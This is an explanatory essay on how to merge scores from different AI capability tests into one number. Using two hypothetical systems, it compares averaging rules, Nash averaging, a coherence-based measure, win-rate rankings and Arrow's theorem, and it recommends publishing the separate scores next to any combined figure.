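Suppose testers have made their scores comparable, so that a 60 represents the same standard on a language test, in a simulation and on a robot. They still have to decide whether to merge the three scores, and how. Two imaginary systems show how much depends on the method:

| System | Language | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 10 |
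| B | 60 | 60 | 50 |

System A is strong at language but can barely control a robot, while system B is mediocre at everything, yet both have a total score of 170.

### Four ways to merge the scores

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Geometric mean | 39.8 | 56.5 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 50 |
| At least 50 on every test | Fails | Passes |

Using the arithmetic mean defines generality as total ability, so an extra point for language makes up for a lost point with robots. If the scores are success rates and a user's tasks come equally from the three kinds, the mean is the share of tasks that the system will complete. Adams and colleagues take a similar approach in the I-athlon, where they want the total to matter more than any single event.

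The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. It treats generality as being able to use different abilities together. Suppose a job requires one independent success of each kind. System A completes it 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 6.3% of the time, and system B 18% of the time. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as these products.

Under the lowest-score rule, a general system is one without a serious weakness. System A's score stays at 10 however much its language improves. The pass-all rule sets a minimum standard, like a driving test, as do the Metaculus criteria for AGI. Scores above the pass mark earn no extra credit, so a system with scores of 100, 100 and 49 fails while system B passes.

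B's pass also depends partly on chance. If its true success rate with robots is 50% and testers give it 20 attempts, it has only a 59% chance of succeeding in at least ten. The risk of failing at least one test by chance grows with the number of tests. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

The choice of rule also affects what developers work on. If A's developers can add 10 points to either its language score or its robot score, either improvement raises its arithmetic mean to 60. But the language improvement raises its geometric mean only to 41.2, while the robot improvement raises it to 50.1.

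### Counting the same ability twice

If the testers add a second language test and both systems get the same scores as on the first, the arithmetic means become 65 for A and 57.5 for B, so A leads although neither system has changed. The geometric means change to 48.8 for A and 57.3 for B, so B leads, but A would lead with four identical language tests. The lowest-score and pass-all rules give the same results as before.

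Adding a test that closely resembles an existing one can reverse a ranking based on average scores. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three systems average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

A simple remedy is to average the tests within each kind, then average the three results. A and B would then tie again, however many language tests there were. But someone has to choose the groups, and that choice also sets weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten equally weighted areas, three of which concern memory, so memory counts three times as much as mathematics.

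### Letting a game set the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which calculates the weights so that people don't have to choose them. It uses an imaginary game in which one player picks a system, or a mixture of systems, and wants a high score, while the other picks a test, or a mixture of tests, and wants a low score. They reach a Nash equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Each test's weight is its share of the mixture of tests at that equilibrium. If the game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the shares most evenly.

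For A and B, the test player chooses the robot test and the system player chooses B. The system player wouldn't switch to A, which scores only 10 with robots. The test player wouldn't switch either, because B scores 50 with robots and 60 on each of the other two tests. The robot test therefore gets all the weight, and the Nash averages are 10 for A and 50 for B. Copying the language test wouldn't change these averages, because the copy would get no weight. Copying the robot test wouldn't change them either, because the two copies would share its weight.

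One drawback is that the weights depend on which systems take part. Suppose a system C joins, with scores of 20 for language, 50 for simulation and 90 for robots. In the new equilibrium, language and robots each get half the weight and simulation gets none. B and C both score 55, and A's score rises from 10 to 50 even though A has not changed.

The weights can also change abruptly. If B's language score were 51 instead of 60, A and B would still get 10 and 50. But if it were 49, language would be B's weakest test, the weight would split almost equally between language and robots, and both systems would score 49.5. A two-point drop in B's language score would therefore raise A's score by almost 40 points. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way.

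They also acknowledge that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. A hospital choosing a robot might care about simulation results that get no weight in the equilibrium. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the related objections that the method may judge systems on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that it provides no way to give important tasks extra weight.

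Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the collection had too many games that suited programs and too few that tested specifically human skills. But the tie is partly a product of the method, which gives the same score to every player with a share in the equilibrium.

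Nash averaging is most useful for a collection of hundreds of tests whose overlaps nobody understands. In a battery of language, simulation and robot tests, the designers already know which tests belong together, so averaging within each kind of test is easier to explain and avoids the jumps.

### Penalising an uneven profile

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues because a high score in one area can hide a complete failure in another. The proposed replacement uses a family of averages:

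$M_p = \left(\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$

Here $s_i$ is the score in area $i$, $n$ is the number of areas, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. With $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

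Fourati doesn't choose a single value of $p$, but averages the results over the range from −1 to 1:

$\dfrac{1}{2}\displaystyle\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$

System A gets about 40 on this measure and system B about 56.5. For the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, the results are much lower than the averages:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
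| GPT-4 (2023) | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 58% | 16% | 24% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.)

GPT-5 falls so far mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% in that area and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, at 61%, but its coherence-based score would be about 55%, compared with 24% for GPT-5.

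The size of that jump depends on the floor, the value used in place of zeros. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with $10^{-6}$. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5 would get about 36% rather than 24%. The floor has nothing to do with GPT-5's abilities, yet it changes the score by 12 points, so testers who use this measure should publish the floor and show results for several values.

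The result also depends on the level at which testers apply the combining rule. Fourati keeps the published score for each area, even though each is already an average. For example, GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules. A weighted geometric mean of the same component scores would be 19%.

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human abilities have no common unit.

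Fourati also gives a more useful demonstration, merging 17 benchmark scores for models released in 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5), but Sonnet has a higher geometric mean (42.3 to 39.7). The order changes because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet 36.2%. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads on both means.

Whether one weakness should count this much depends on whether it limits the system's other abilities. Fourati argues that it often does, since poor working memory, for example, can limit people's reasoning. Inaccurate mouse clicks similarly limit computer use. But a weak robot score doesn't stop a model from proving a theorem. The penalty is therefore reasonable for a system that has to run a household, but much less so for one that only does mathematics.

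### Rankings that change when another system joins

Some leaderboards use only the order of the systems on each test instead of averaging their scores. HELM, a large collection of language benchmarks, ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against other models. By this rule A beats B because it wins two of the three tests. A's 10-point lead in simulation counts as much as B's 40-point lead with robots.

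Adding two weaker systems that both score 50, 50 and 30 puts B in the lead, even though A's and B's scores stay the same. The new systems lose to B on every test but beat A on the robot test, so A now wins 6 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem with elections. They treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tests and three models, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

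- No single test always decides the result.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the final ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

The win rate breaks the condition about two models, as the example shows. The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt found that these can be fragile too. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They measured each benchmark's diversity, or how much its tests disagree about the ranking, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. They also searched for the largest change they could cause in the final ranking without altering how the models compared on any test.

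The researchers added weaker models to the win-rate benchmarks. In the other benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models but should keep their order. Doing this to half of the robot test would reduce B's lead on that test from 40 points to 20. A would then lead B by 6.7 points overall, although B would still be better with robots.

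More diverse benchmarks were also less stable. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity to these changes was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, which has a diversity of 0.82, one of the 100 models could move by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, the largest move was about nine places among 28 models. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive changes, so adding a new model in the ordinary way would usually shift the rankings less.

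A battery of language, simulation and robot tests is deliberately diverse, so a single ranking based on it will probably be unstable. Testers could make the ranking more stable by removing the tests that rank systems differently from the others, but those tests are the reason to use a battery.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow*, because Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable combination of rankings, but real tests may follow a pattern that avoids the problem. Even so, when they ranked language models by accuracy, speed and output length, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 of 57 subjects.

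In one such pattern, called *single-peaked*, researchers can arrange the systems in a line so that each test has one top-scoring system and scores fall with distance from it on either side. Comparing each pair of systems by a majority of tests then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a system that fits the pattern can't reverse the order of the others. The pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues checked. A mixed battery might fit it too, with language specialists at one end of the line and robot specialists at the other. But A would still rank ahead of B by two tests to one, so even a stable ranking can hide a very weak robot score.

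### What one number is good for

Despite these problems, a single number makes a long trend much easier to see, because a combined index can continue as new tests replace saturated ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The index links benchmarks instead of averaging them, but it serves the same purpose as an average.

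Combining scores also reduces noise. If three scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, their average has a margin of error about 58% as wide as each score's. A small improvement on all three tests may therefore be clear in the average before it is clear on any single test.

Rules and agreements need thresholds, which are simpler to write for one number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt common limits. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training.

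Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could therefore gain important abilities without its loss changing. A combined test score would include those abilities, but could still hide the one that matters. A limit at an average of 60 would stop neither A nor B. A's 90 for language is more relevant than its average to concerns about AI speeding up AI research, and B's 50 with robots is more relevant than its average to concerns about machines acting in the physical world.

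The public finds one number easier to follow than ten. If testers don't provide an overall score, other people may choose one, as OpenAI did when it used a single ARC-AGI-3 score to announce the age of AGI. If testers publish a combined score and its formula, others can at least check it.

### What a profile adds

With a capability profile, the developers of A can see that they should find out why it fails with robots, and the developers of B can see that they have room to improve in every area. Neither team could tell where to start from the average of 56.7.

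Burnell and colleagues show how to draw conclusions from a profile without calculating a total. A system below the human median in any of their ten faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, while one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many. Their most demanding example is a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, though they would still want further checks because no sample of people covers the full range of human ability. These are versions of the pass-all rule, but the profile also shows which faculties a system failed on and by how much.

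A profile, which gives a separate score for each test, has disadvantages too. It ranks one system above another only if that system does at least as well on every test and better on at least one, so it can't rank two systems that each do better on a different test. Each score may also be an average that hides a weakness, so testers should publish the results for individual tasks as well.

### Publishing both

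Testers can report both a combined number and the separate scores behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten separate scores next to their total. Fourati recommends reporting both the ordinary average and a measure of balance, and accepts that no single figure can fully describe general intelligence.

For systems A and B, a useful report would start with the three scores and their margins of error, then give the arithmetic and geometric means and the weights used. The two means would show that the systems have the same total but that A's abilities are much less even.

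The report could also give the weights at which the ranking changes. If language and simulation share the remaining weight equally, B leads whenever robots count for more than a third of the total. A translation agency and a warehouse could then use the same results and reasonably choose different systems.
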